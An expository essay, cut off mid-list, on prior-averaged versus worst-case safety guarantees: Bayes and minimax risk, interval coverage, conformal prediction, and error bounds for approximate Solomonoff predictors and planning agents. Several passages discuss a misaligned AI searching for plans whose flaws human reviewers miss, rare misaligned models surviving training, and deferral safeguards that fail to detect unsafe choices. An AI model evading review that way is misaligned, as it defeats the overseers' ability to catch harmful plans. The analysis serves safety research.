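# Prior-averaged and worst-case guarantees in AI safety arguments

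## What is averaged, and what must hold in every case

A claim that an AI system is safe is a claim about how often it will fail, made without knowing all the facts that determine the failure rate. Two established kinds of guarantee deal with this ignorance. A prior-averaged guarantee bounds the average failure rate across the possible states of the facts, weighted by their plausibility. A worst-case guarantee bounds the failure rate for every state in a specified class. Statisticians debated the merits of the two long before there were AI systems to assess. The debate matters in AI safety because the failures people fear most are rare and severe, and the average failure rate can be low even when such failures are possible.

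*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which optimises and reports average-case performance, with alignment research, which has to bound worst-case outcomes. Alignment research tries to keep the objectives and behaviour of capable systems compatible with human values. Navaie writes that a success rate of 99.9% would count as excellent in most of AI, but the remaining 0.1% could hide an existential catastrophe. Whether it does depends on what the 99.9% is averaged over, which the phrase "average-case" does not specify.

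### The two guarantees

Write θ for a hypothesis, meaning one complete way the unknown facts might be. For a language model, θ might settle whether training has left it with a hidden goal. The prior gives each hypothesis a weight w(θ) before anyone has seen the data, and the weights sum to 1. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of those data under that hypothesis and rescales the results to sum to 1 again. These new weights are the posterior. A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. Let the loss be 1 when a use of the system ends in the failure in question and 0 otherwise. The expected loss under θ is then the failure rate f(θ): the probability that one use ends in that failure, under a stated distribution of uses. The two guarantees are:

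- prior-averaged: Σ w(θ) f(θ) ≤ ε, summing over all θ
- worst-case: f(θ) ≤ ε for every θ in the class

A worst-case guarantee implies the corresponding prior-averaged guarantee for any prior on the class, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. The converse does not hold.

Statisticians call the worst-case measure minimax risk and the prior-averaged measure Bayes risk. Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, describes minimax risk as the outcome of a game in which a learner commits to an algorithm and an adversary who knows the algorithm then picks the θ that maximizes the learner's loss. Bayes risk is the smallest average loss that any learner can reach when θ comes from a known prior. Majumdar criticizes both, because minimax risk leaves out everything the learner knows beyond the fact that θ lies in the class, while Bayes risk requires the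 learner to know "nature's prior", the distribution that really produced θ. For a question such as whether one particular model has a hidden goal, it is hard to say what nature's prior would be, so the weights in the average are somebody's judgement.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that an agent should be evaluated using the judgement of its designer or a third party, never its own. If the designer builds a prior into the agent, that prior is part of what is being evaluated, so it makes little sense to grade the agent against it. Their measure of performance averages over the designer's uncertainty about the environment and about human preferences. They call performance catastrophic when it falls far enough from the value of deploying no agent towards the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

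They also reject the usual "worst-case value" as a yardstick, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. The central worry in alignment is an agent that does damage as a by-product, as people who cut down a rainforest harm the animals in it without trying to torture them. They calculate this worst-case value by taking the minimum over the agent's policies and then averaging over the prior, so the label "worst-case" means little unless one specifies what the minimum is taken over.

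A guarantee can deliberately combine averaging with a worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contrasts a Bayesian agent, which averages over hypotheses by posterior weight, with an infra-Bayesian agent, which can keep several admissible ways of evaluating a policy and use only the least favourable. With a set of priors, one likewise averages within each prior, then takes the worst result across them.

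### Confidence and credible intervals

The oldest everyday form of the distinction is between two kinds of error bars. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that turns data into a range. Whatever the true value of the parameter, at least 95% of the data sets that could have arisen yield a range containing it. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. With a confidence interval, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains, the parameter is fixed and the interval is random. With a credible interval, the data and the interval are fixed, and the parameter is random in the sense that its value is unknown.

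Credible intervals cover the true parameter θ at their stated rate, but only on average over the prior. Harris and Breheny (2025) give a short proof in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*. They average the coverage at each θ, weighted by the prior, and swap the order of integration. For every possible data set, a 95% credible interval contains exactly 95% of the posterior probability, so the average over data sets is also 95%. The proof assumes that the model gives the right probabilities for the data under each θ.

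Their example shows how much coverage can vary with θ under such an average. A measurement y is normal around θ with variance 1, and the prior on θ is normal around 0 with variance 1. The 80% credible interval is y/2 ± 0.91. Its coverage is 93% when θ is 0, about 43% when θ is 2 and about 12% when θ is 3. The prior-weighted average is still exactly 80%, because less than 5% of the prior's weight lies beyond ±2.

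Coverage can fall even lower than 12%. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) report in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* that in some problems a 95% credible interval has zero coverage at certain parameter values. They work in particle physics, where researchers usually require the stated coverage at every parameter value because the true value is unknown. They acknowledge that this requirement may be too cautious, because coverage dips at different values in different experiments, so a series of experiments could still reach the stated rate overall. Most frequentists in their field do not accept this argument. Requiring coverage everywhere also has drawbacks, since some frequentist procedures return an empty interval or one that spans the entire physically allowed range.

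Wasserman (2008), in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, sides fully with the physicists. They produce many intervals over time, and later measurements will determine many of the parameters precisely enough to check how often the intervals contained the true values. The 95% frequentist intervals will do so at the stated rate, but Bayesian intervals in general will not. They would if the true values were distributed according to the priors, but nothing in nature ensures this. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has defended frequentist methods on related grounds. Wasserman adds that the terms "Bayesian" and "frequentist" apply to analyses, not people.

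Another argument for worst-case guarantees applies directly to safety claims, because developers, regulators and the public seldom share a prior. *A Bayesian Critic for Frequentist Procedures* (Andrews, Essig Aberg and Shapiro, 2026) defines a frequentist guarantee as a claim about every data-generating process in a class. Readers who disagree about which processes are plausible can all rely on the guarantee if the class contains every process that any of them finds plausible. They must agree that the class is wide enough, but not on how to weight the processes in it. For wide classes, the guarantee often rests on large-sample approximations whose accuracy depends on the unknown true process.

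### Three averages under one name

"Average-case" can refer to an average over hypotheses, weighted by the prior; over inputs, weighted by the deployment distribution (how often each kind of input or situation arises in use); or over the random samples of data that might have been used to train or calibrate the system. A guarantee may hold in every case for one of these and only on average for another.

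Conformal prediction, for example, takes a trained predictor and a calibration set of labelled examples, and returns a set of answers for each new input. The set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, where the user picks α. This holds for every distribution of the data, provided the calibration examples and the new case come from the same distribution, so the guarantee is worst-case over hypotheses. But the probability is an average over the calibration set, the new input and the response, as Colombo (2026) explains in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. Better engineering cannot remove the average over inputs, because no finite calibration set can guarantee the stated coverage at each input for all data distributions.

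The average over calibration samples is easy to overlook. A hospital calibrates its tool once, on one set of patients, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an "unlucky" draw may leave it with poor coverage from then on. A stricter result shows that coverage falls more than γ below the target for at most a fraction e^(−2nγ²) of calibration sets of n examples. For a 95% target and 1,000 examples, at least 99.3% of calibration sets give 90% coverage or better. With 100 examples, the bound guarantees this for only 39% of them.

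| Guarantee | Over hypotheses | Over inputs | Over samples of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | every one in the class | does not arise | averaged |
| 95% credible interval | averaged | does not arise | every one |
| Conformal prediction, usual form | every one | averaged | averaged |
| Conformal prediction, stricter form | every one | averaged | all but a small share |

For deployed language models, averaging over inputs often hides more than averaging over anything else. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports on 34 models answering medical questions without reference material. The average rate of high-risk errors across the questions was 12.0%, but on the worst question 33 of the 34 models made one. The average therefore doesn't protect a patient whose case resembles that question. Language models also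 sample their responses, so the output can vary even when the input is fixed. For this reason, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies the probability of a harmful output to a single query.

### The division rule

How much does an average reveal about a single case? Suppose the prior-averaged guarantee holds, so that Σ w(θ) f(θ) ≤ ε. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed ε. Hence w(θ) f(θ) ≤ ε, and dividing by the weight gives

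f(θ) ≤ ε / w(θ).

If the average failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the failure rate is at most 1% under a hypothesis with a weight of 1%, and at most 10% under one with a weight of 0.1%. At weights of 1 in 10,000 or less, the bound is 100% or more, so it rules nothing out. For a family of hypotheses, dividing the bound on the overall average by the family's total weight gives a bound on the average failure rate within the family.

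The bound is crude, but nobody can improve on it without further information, because all the failures might occur under that one hypothesis. Majumdar reaches the same division differently, by bounding the product of prior weight and risk for every θ at once. For some learning problems, he also shows that for any algorithm the product must reach a certain size at some θ. In those problems, a learner that does very well where the prior is high must do badly somewhere the prior is low.

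The loss also occurs outside contrived examples. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor that falls short of the ideal Bayesian one by a small amount η. Its extra error is of order η when averaged over the prior, but can be of order η/w in an environment with prior weight w. The paper proves that, for infinitely many environments, an approximation of that quality can have an error this large.

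The rule also applies to inputs. If a conformal predictor misses with probability α on average, then at most a share δ of inputs can have a miss rate above α/δ. At α = 5%, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. This is a weak guarantee, and for 95% of inputs the guaranteed coverage drops to zero. Colombo derives a second bound from the variance of coverage across inputs, which measures how unevenly the misses are spread. A variance of 0.01, typical of the estimates on the four datasets in the paper, raises the guaranteed coverage for 90% of inputs from 50% to 65%.

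### Two systems with the same average

Suppose System A fails on every use in one possible world, which has prior weight 0.001, and never fails in any other. System B fails in 0.1% of uses in every possible world, independently across uses. Both have a prior-averaged failure rate of 0.001, but only B satisfies the worst-case guarantee f(θ) ≤ 0.001. For A, the division rule allows a failure rate of up to 100% in the bad world, which is A's actual failure rate there.

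Each system has one expected failure over 1,000 uses. System A has a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 failures. System B has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of failing at least once, and practically no chance of failing every time.

The usual extrapolation to deployment cannot distinguish the two systems. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the estimated failure probability to get expected failures. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is 1 for both systems.

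Faults shared by real applications behave rather like System A. A small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern among lenders and employers. If they all use one model, they will all reject an applicant whom it misjudges. The important measure is then the probability that all the decisions fail together, which cannot be determined from each decision-maker's own error rate.

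Which system is safer depends on the loss. B is the better choice where society can absorb scattered failures but not a thousand at once. A is safer when failures are catastrophic, meaning so large or irreversible that even one is unacceptable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has such failures in mind when he argues for attention to worst-case performance. Over 1,000 uses, A has a 0.1% chance of disaster and B has a 63% chance, even though B has the worst-case guarantee. A per-use bound that holds in every world must still be low enough for the number of uses. To bring B's chance of any failure in 1,000 uses down to 0.1%, its failure rate would have to be about one in a million. Aviation regulators set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but Navaie warns against copying the figure because alignment lacks the base rates and well-defined failure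 modes that make it meaningful.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

People who work on alignment often assume that whatever can go wrong will. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) distinguishes several reasons for this assumption that are easy to confuse.

One reason to require a guarantee that holds in every case is that something is optimising against you. If ten clever reviewers check the plans of an AI with bad aims, the AI will look for a plan whose flaw they miss. Even if only a small fraction of possible plans would be devastating, that doesn't help, because the AI is not choosing at random. Majumdar's adversary is a real opponent here, so an average over plans uses the wrong weights.

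A second reason sounds similar but is an average-case argument. Perhaps most of the models that training could produce are bad, so training will probably produce a bad one even if nothing steers it there. Shlegeris points out that if half of these models were aligned, the chance of survival would be 50%.

Other reasons concern where to put one's effort. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every line, even though most lines have none, because a scheme that works under that assumption also works on lines without one. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may still work on the more pessimistic scenarios, because a little more progress changes the odds most when they are close to even. There may also be a hundred separate mishaps, each improbable, that are worth preventing one by one. Finally, planners tend to be too optimistic, so their estimates need correcting towards pessimism.

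Shlegeris had conflated the first two reasons until shortly before writing the post, and distinguishing them is a reply to a good deal of worst-case reasoning about training. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, is not an adversary choosing the worst possible model. If rare misaligned models could slip through training, then "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". In the notation above, the chance of ending up with a bad model is the total weight of the bad models, so adding one of negligible weight barely changes it.

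The reply applies to how the training procedure selects a model, but not to the choices a misaligned model makes once it is running, where blocking only some of its strategies achieves little. The reply also requires an estimate of how common bad models are.

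## Theorems about prediction averaged over a prior

For the task of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, theorems put a figure on what a low prior weight costs. The hypotheses in this setting are environments, meaning probability distributions over sequences, one of which generates the data. A Bayesian predictor gives each environment ν a prior weight w(ν) and predicts with the weighted average of them all, the mixture:

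ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that environment ν produces the sequence x. Bayes' rule updates the weights as symbols arrive. The theory assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment, μ, has positive weight.

### The cost of learning which environment is true

Most of the theory rests on one inequality. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of the terms is w μ(x), where w is the true environment's weight. Hence, for every sequence x, however long,

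ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x).

Suppose first that the true environment μ always produces the same sequence. Then μ gives every opening stretch of that sequence probability 1, so the mixture gives it at least w. The mixture's probability is the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that it gave to each correct symbol in turn, so taking logarithms shows that the terms ln(1/p) add up to at most ln(1/w). Each shortfall 1 − p is at most ln(1/p), so the shortfalls also add up to at most ln(1/w), even over an infinite sequence. This proof is from Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006).

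When the environment is random, the error at each step is the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability, summed over the possible next symbols. This error is at most the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergences at successive steps add up to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), which is at most ln(1/w) by the inequality. The total expected squared error is therefore also at most ln(1/w), which is a theorem in Hutter's earlier *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*.

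For an environment with a prior weight of one in a million, the total is at most 13.8. On average, fewer than 1,400 predictions will ever give a symbol a probability that is wrong by more than 0.1. Halving the prior weight adds only 0.69 to the bound. If the class contains an environment close to the true one, but not the true one itself, the bound grows by the divergence between the two.

This guarantee covers every environment in the class, although its strength depends on the prior. It still averages over the sequences an environment might produce. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that it gives no worst-case bound for an individual sequence.

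### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory in the 1960s, proposed a prior for when nobody knows which environments to consider. It covers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. If the shortest program that generates an environment on some fixed universal computer is K bits long, the environment gets a weight of about 2^(−K), and the error bound becomes K ln 2. For K = 20, the weight is about one in a million and the bound is 13.9.

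Hutter argues that no other computable prior with a short description does much better. Changing the universal computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates programs from one machine to the other, so it adds at most a constant to the bound.

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) describes a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are small, and is then suddenly given questions about linguistics. The errors will surely return. Solomonoff replies that a source covering both subjects has a much longer program than one covering algebra alone, so K was larger than it seemed and the bound always allowed for the new errors. This is a sound defence of the theorem, but it offers little reassurance about catastrophic failure, since a total error of 13.9 still allows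 a serious mistake after a long accurate record.

### Predictors that only approximate the mixture

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture exactly, but training with log loss, the usual objective for language models, can approximate it. The log loss on a sequence is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave it, which is also the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using those predictions. If training draws an environment from the prior and then a sequence from that environment, no predictor has a lower average log loss than the mixture. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) used this fact to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, using sequences generated by universal Turing machines.

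A trained network ρ will fall short of the minimum loss by some amount η. This shortfall equals the KL divergence from ξ to ρ, in bits, over the whole sequence. Li and Teng prove two bounds on what it does to the squared error:

- averaged over the prior, ρ's total error exceeds the mixture's by at most (ln 2) η;
- in a single environment of weight w, ρ's total error is at most about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

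The first bound holds because the mixture's prediction is always the posterior mean of the environments' predictions. The average squared distance from a set of points to any point is their variance plus the squared distance from that point to their mean. Replacing ξ with ρ therefore adds the squared gap between the two predictors to the average squared error, and these gaps sum to at most (ln 2) η. In the second bound, the term η/w has the same form as the division rule.

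Take η = 0.01 and K = 20, and treat the weight as exactly 2^(−20), or 1 in 1,048,576. The average excess error is at most 0.007. In the single environment, η/w is about 10,500. Li and Teng construct a predictor with an error of this order in four steps:

1. Pick an environment that always produces the same binary sequence. Find an opening stretch of it, the prefix, whose probability q under the mixture is about as small as w. A sequence that starts this way almost always comes from this environment.
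2. Build ρ by copying the mixture everywhere except for the N predictions that follow the prefix along this sequence. There, ρ gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.
3. Add up the training cost. A sequence drawn from the mixture reaches each altered prediction with probability at most q, and a coin flip costs at most one extra bit there. The total is at most qN bits, so N can be as large as 10,485 without exceeding η = 0.01.
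4. Add up the error in the chosen environment. It always produces the prefix, so it reaches all 10,485 altered predictions. The correct symbol has probability 1 and ρ gives it one half, which makes the squared error ¼ + ¼ = ½ each time. The total is about 5,240.

The ideal mixture's total error in this environment is at most 13.9. But an error of 5,240 here adds only 0.005 to the average, because it is multiplied by the environment's prior weight.

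Infinitely many environments have such prefixes. Li and Teng consider strings made of m ones, a zero and then m arbitrary bits. There are 2^m of these strings but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one string has no description shorter than m bits. The environment that prints this string and then zeros forever has a suitable prefix, and different values of m give different environments. The constants depend on the universal computer, so the figures above are orders of magnitude.

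The logarithm and the reciprocal differ so much because they measure errors made at different stages. The ideal predictor incurs a loss of log(1/w) while identifying its environment from the evidence. In the construction, ρ still guesses after the prefix has practically identified the environment. Its average error stays small because the total across environments, weighted by the prior, is limited to 0.01 bits. If one rare environment accounts for all of that, ρ can have no such error in the others.

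The average guarantee also depends on the error measure. Li and Teng give an example with two environments in which the average excess is of order √η under the squared Hellinger distance, another common measure. For η = 0.01, that is of order 0.1.

### When the mix of environments changes

Models rarely face the mix of tasks they trained on. Suppose that the new prior gives no environment more than C times its old weight. Li and Teng prove that ρ's average error under the new prior exceeds that of the ideal mixture for that prior by at most

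(ln 2) (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

With η = 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

| Largest increase in any weight (C) | Bound on average excess error |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 2^20 (all weight on one environment with K = 20) | 7,900 |

At C = 10, 2.3 of the bound's 3.2 comes from holding the wrong prior and would remain if η were zero. In the last row, nearly all of the bound comes from the approximation. A prior-averaged guarantee is therefore useful for deployment if one can show that no kind of task becomes much more common there than it was in training. It is of little use for a task that was one in a million in training but is the only one that matters in deployment.

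For an approximate predictor, even the choice of universal computer can matter a lot. If translating between two machines takes up to c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. Hutter regards c = 100 as reasonable. This adds at most about 69 to the error bound for the ideal mixture, but it allows η to grow by a factor of 4^100 for an approximation.

Li and Teng conclude that, in practice, if developers devote a fraction λ of training to an important family of tasks, then C is at most 1/λ for tests on that family, however rare the family was before. If λ is 1% and η is the same, the bound on the family's average excess is about 9. A larger λ weakens the bound for everything else, and the excess on an individual task in the family can still be far above the average.

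They also propose changing the objective. Developers can label the categories of training tasks and minimise the excess loss in the worst category, which removes the division by the category's weight. Or they can minimise the average square of the log loss, which replaces η/w with its square root but adds a term that grows slowly with sequence length. In the example, 10,500 would become about 100 if the shortfall on the new objective were also 0.01. Unlike labelling, the squared loss doesn't require developers to think of the categories in advance.

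All these results assume a known η, the shortfall over the whole population of sequences. A predictor trained on a finite sample may give probability zero to an event absent from its training set. Li and Teng's example is a fair coin and a learner that must choose between "always 0" and "1 a quarter of the time". If all m training flips come up 0, which happens with probability 2^(−m), the learner chooses "always 0" and its expected log loss is infinite. The average over possible training sets is therefore infinite too, for any m. With squared error, the part due to sampling shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence, so it can be extremely slow when some sequences are very rare.

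### Agents that act on their predictions

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis from a passive predictor to an agent that uses a learned predictor to choose its actions and so influences which sequences it encounters. The training data come from one policy, or rule for choosing actions, and the deployed agent follows another. Let κ be the largest factor by which the deployed policy makes any combination of history and next action more frequent than it was in training, averaged over tasks. The term η/w in the error bound then becomes κη/w. If κ is 100 in the running example, the possible error rises from the order of 10,000 to the order of a million, provided the episode is long enough to contain that much error.

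The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. Suwandi shows that the penalty at a given point is the product of two ratios. The first is how often the deployed policy reaches that point divided by how often the training policy did. The second is the task's posterior weight at that point divided by its prior weight, w. If the observations so far fit every task equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the task's rarity does not increase the penalty. If they have identified the task with certainty, the second ratio is 1/w and the two kinds of rarity multiply in full.

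The penalty remains even if the rare action comes before the environment reveals the task. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent first takes an action that training used with probability ε. The environment then reveals which of two tasks it is, and the agent makes a prediction at a third step. If the rarer task has weight w, a training episode reaches the third step of that task after the rare action with probability wε. When w is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 100, that is one training episode in 100,000, but the deployed agent reaches this point every time it has that task. Suwandi also proves that infinitely many computable environments can have an error of order κη2^K under Solomonoff's prior. Using only computable predictors does not remove the penalty.

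Planning makes this worse because a planner searches for the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose an agent must choose 20 binary actions in a row. Every sequence succeeds with probability ½ except twenty zeros, which succeeds with probability ¼. The learned model is right about all the other sequences but predicts ¾ for twenty zeros. Random actions in training produce twenty zeros about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss, but the planner chooses that sequence every time. Buck Shlegeris's argument that training is not an adversary does not rule out this failure, because the agent's own search finds the model's worst mistake even though the agent has no bad aims.

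Suwandi has a more encouraging result for returns between 0 and 1. A branch is poorly covered if the deployed policy visits it more than c times as often as training did. The error in a policy's predicted value is at most the probability of entering a poorly covered branch plus √(½ (ln 2) c η). The same bound applies to the error in the predicted probability of any event, including a catastrophe. With η = 0.01 and c = 10, the second term is 0.19, which is far too coarse for rare failures. For the bound to be one in a million, even with perfect coverage (c = 1), η would have to be about 3 × 10^(−12) bits.

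The guarantee also weakens after a rare history. If a history occurs in a fraction p of training episodes, the bound on the loss after it is η/p. If η is 0.01 bits per episode, the bound after a one-in-a-thousand history is 10 bits. Suwandi gives a two-step example that reaches this bound, so no better general bound exists.

### Two planners that defer identically

One safeguard is to have an agent hand control to a human mentor when its expected value falls below a threshold. Golden Handcuffs, a proposed design for a cautious Bayesian agent, uses a rule of this kind. An agent with an approximate model might defer at the wrong moments. Suwandi shows that it makes the same decision as it would with the ideal model if the ideal expected value is far enough from the threshold. The required margin grows in proportion to the range of possible returns.

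The two agents can defer in the same cases without being equally safe. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks and two actions. In the first task, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0; in the second, the rewards are reversed. Under the mixture, both actions have an expected reward of ½, and the ideal planner breaks the tie by choosing A. The learned model slightly overestimates B's reward, so its planner chooses B. Both planners' estimates of their expected reward are at least ½, which is above the deferral threshold of 0, so neither defers.

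Suppose failure means a payoff of 0 and the first task is the real one. Then the learned planner always fails, while the ideal planner never does. If the model overestimates B by 0.01, η is only about 0.00014 bits, and the same result holds for any smaller overestimate.

The example depends on an exact tie, and the learned planner is the safe one in the second task. Averaged over the prior, both planners fail half the time. That the approximation doesn't worsen average performance doesn't imply that it is safe in the task at hand. A deferral rule based on expected value can't justify that inference, because it uses only the average.

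### What this implies for trained models

A model with a low average log loss has a prior-averaged guarantee about prediction. Under these theorems, the guarantee extends to moderately different mixes of tasks and to actions that training covered well. The model can still make a very large error in one rare environment, and a small error on a rare branch can lead a planner to make a bad choice every time. A developer learns more about rare and important families of tasks by measuring the loss on them separately than by further improving the overall average. For agents, the check has to include rare actions, because adding more tasks does not make those actions more common within each task.

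These theorems don't show that trained networks make such errors. The proofs construct a bad predictor by hand for each target environment, and no theorem here shows that gradient descent would find one. Suwandi states that none of the results explains how a trained network behaves. Li and Teng think their work helps to explain why models can score well on benchmarks and badly in rare environments, but the theorems establish only that the objective allows this combination. A large prediction error also need not be catastrophic, since predicting a string of zeros badly does no harm.

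It is also unclear how closely the theory's starting point fits real models. Genewein and colleagues report that networks have matched exact Bayesian inference on some fairly complex sources. They also cite tests by Falck and colleagues in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian inference must satisfy. They attribute the violations to the gap between an ideal predictor and a finite one. Suwandi proves that on Solomonoff's mixture, this gap, η, eventually grows at least in proportion to the sequence's length for any fixed computable predictor. An η of 0.01 is therefore a generous assumption for long sequences.

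Suwandi suggests studying how much of the permitted damage occurs in practice by using small artificial worlds with a finite list of tasks. In these worlds, researchers can calculate the ideal predictions and the value of every policy exactly, then measure how close trained predictors come to the worst cases.

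## How a wrong prior undermines the guarantee

The bounds on prediction error depend on w, the prior weight of the true environment. A prior can be wrong in three ways: it may give the true environment no weight, give it far too little, or predict ordinary data well but be badly wrong about rare, extreme events. Too little weight is often the mildest fault, because it adds only ln(1/w) to a passive predictor's total loss. A weight of zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them. An error about extreme events can last a long time, because ordinary data provide little evidence against it.

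### When the truth has no weight

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution that no hypothesis in the prior matches. Each observation multiplies the ratio of two hypotheses' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over many observations, the logarithm of this factor averages out to the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences from the truth. Even a tiny difference adds up without limit, so the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives an early general result of this kind. It also gives an example in which several hypotheses tie for closest and the posterior never settles on a fixed division of weight among them.

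*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to much larger classes, but only under further conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives two examples where the result fails even though the prior gives positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of the closest distribution.

KL divergence weights each prediction error by how often the event occurs, regardless of how much harm it causes. The closest hypothesis can therefore be a very bad guide to safety. Suppose a system produces ordinary data at each step and, independently, fails with probability 1 in 10,000. Hypotheses A and B start with equal weight. A has the right failure rate but predicts the ordinary data 0.01 bits per step worse than B, which gives failures probability zero.

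The first 1,000 steps have a 90% chance of passing without a failure. If they do, the ordinary data favour B by 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1. The absence of failures adds only 0.14 bits, which brings the odds to about 1,130 to 1. The posterior estimate of the failure rate has then dropped from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 11 million, even though nearly all of this evidence has nothing to do with failures.

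A single failure would eliminate B, but that correction comes too late if the failure is catastrophic. Even that correction disappears if B gives failures a probability of one in a trillion instead of zero, which is still too low by a factor of 100 million. Each failure then favours A by about 27 bits, but failures come once in 10,000 steps on average, and over 10,000 steps the ordinary data favour B by 100 bits. B is therefore closer to the truth in KL divergence, and the posterior settles on it permanently, however many failures occur.

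If the data don't come from one fixed distribution, there may be no closest hypothesis to settle on. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a predictor that assumes independent flips of a coin with unknown bias, when the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The predictions never improve, because at the end of every run the predictor gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, and the next run is entirely the other side.

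The posterior can also do badly when the prior gives a good hypothesis plenty of weight. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which half the points had a random input between −1 and 1 and an output of pure noise around zero. The other half were exactly at (0, 0). They fitted polynomials of degree up to 50, assuming the same amount of noise at every input. The flat line at zero gives the best predictions and belongs to the simplest model, to which the prior gave substantial weight. The posterior still overfitted badly after 100 points, and in their experiments with no limit on the number of models, it moved to ever more complex ones as data accumulated. When the simulated noise was the same at every input, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well.

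The cause is a mismatch between log loss and squared error. A weighted mixture of many curves can achieve a lower log loss than any single curve in the class, but squared error, which people usually want to minimize in a regression, gets much worse. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this in simulations but did not prove it, and they leave open how often it happens with real data.

### When the truth has too little weight

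With a continuous range of hypotheses, each one usually has zero weight, so the natural requirement is that the prior give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that this is enough for the posterior to converge to the truth if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, but may not be enough if there are infinitely many. Freedman had earlier constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of a geometric distribution with parameter ¼. When the data come from that distribution, the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter ¾.

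A theorem by Joseph Doob gives only a prior-averaged guarantee against this: the posterior converges to the truth except on a set of hypotheses with total prior weight zero. Someone who holds the prior is certain that the posterior will converge, but may be wrong if the truth lies in the exceptional set. Diaconis and Freedman note that this set is large in a topological sense: for most pairs of a prior and a truth, the posterior does not converge to the truth.

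Diaconis and Freedman report the usual Bayesian reaction to such constructions: "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." They answer with priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. One example involves estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. The centre has a normal prior, and the shape has a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice, built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For certain true shapes with three humps, the estimate ends up near one wrong value about half the time and near its mirror image otherwise. The ordinary mean or median of the data would find the centre. The same prior works for any true shape that rises to a single peak and then falls, so the failure depends on details that a user is unlikely to check.

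For an agent, even a positive weight on the truth may never grow, because the agent's own choices determine which data it sees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior like Solomonoff's. They pick any computable policy π and build a "dogmatic prior" around it:

1. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ, and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives zero reward for ever.
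2. Give ν and ξ relative weights of 1 and ε. For ε = 0.01, ν has 99% of the total.
3. While the agent follows π, both give the same probability to everything it observes. The posterior weight of ν therefore stays at 99%.
4. With rewards between 0 and 1, a departure has an expected value of at most 0.0099. The agent keeps to π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

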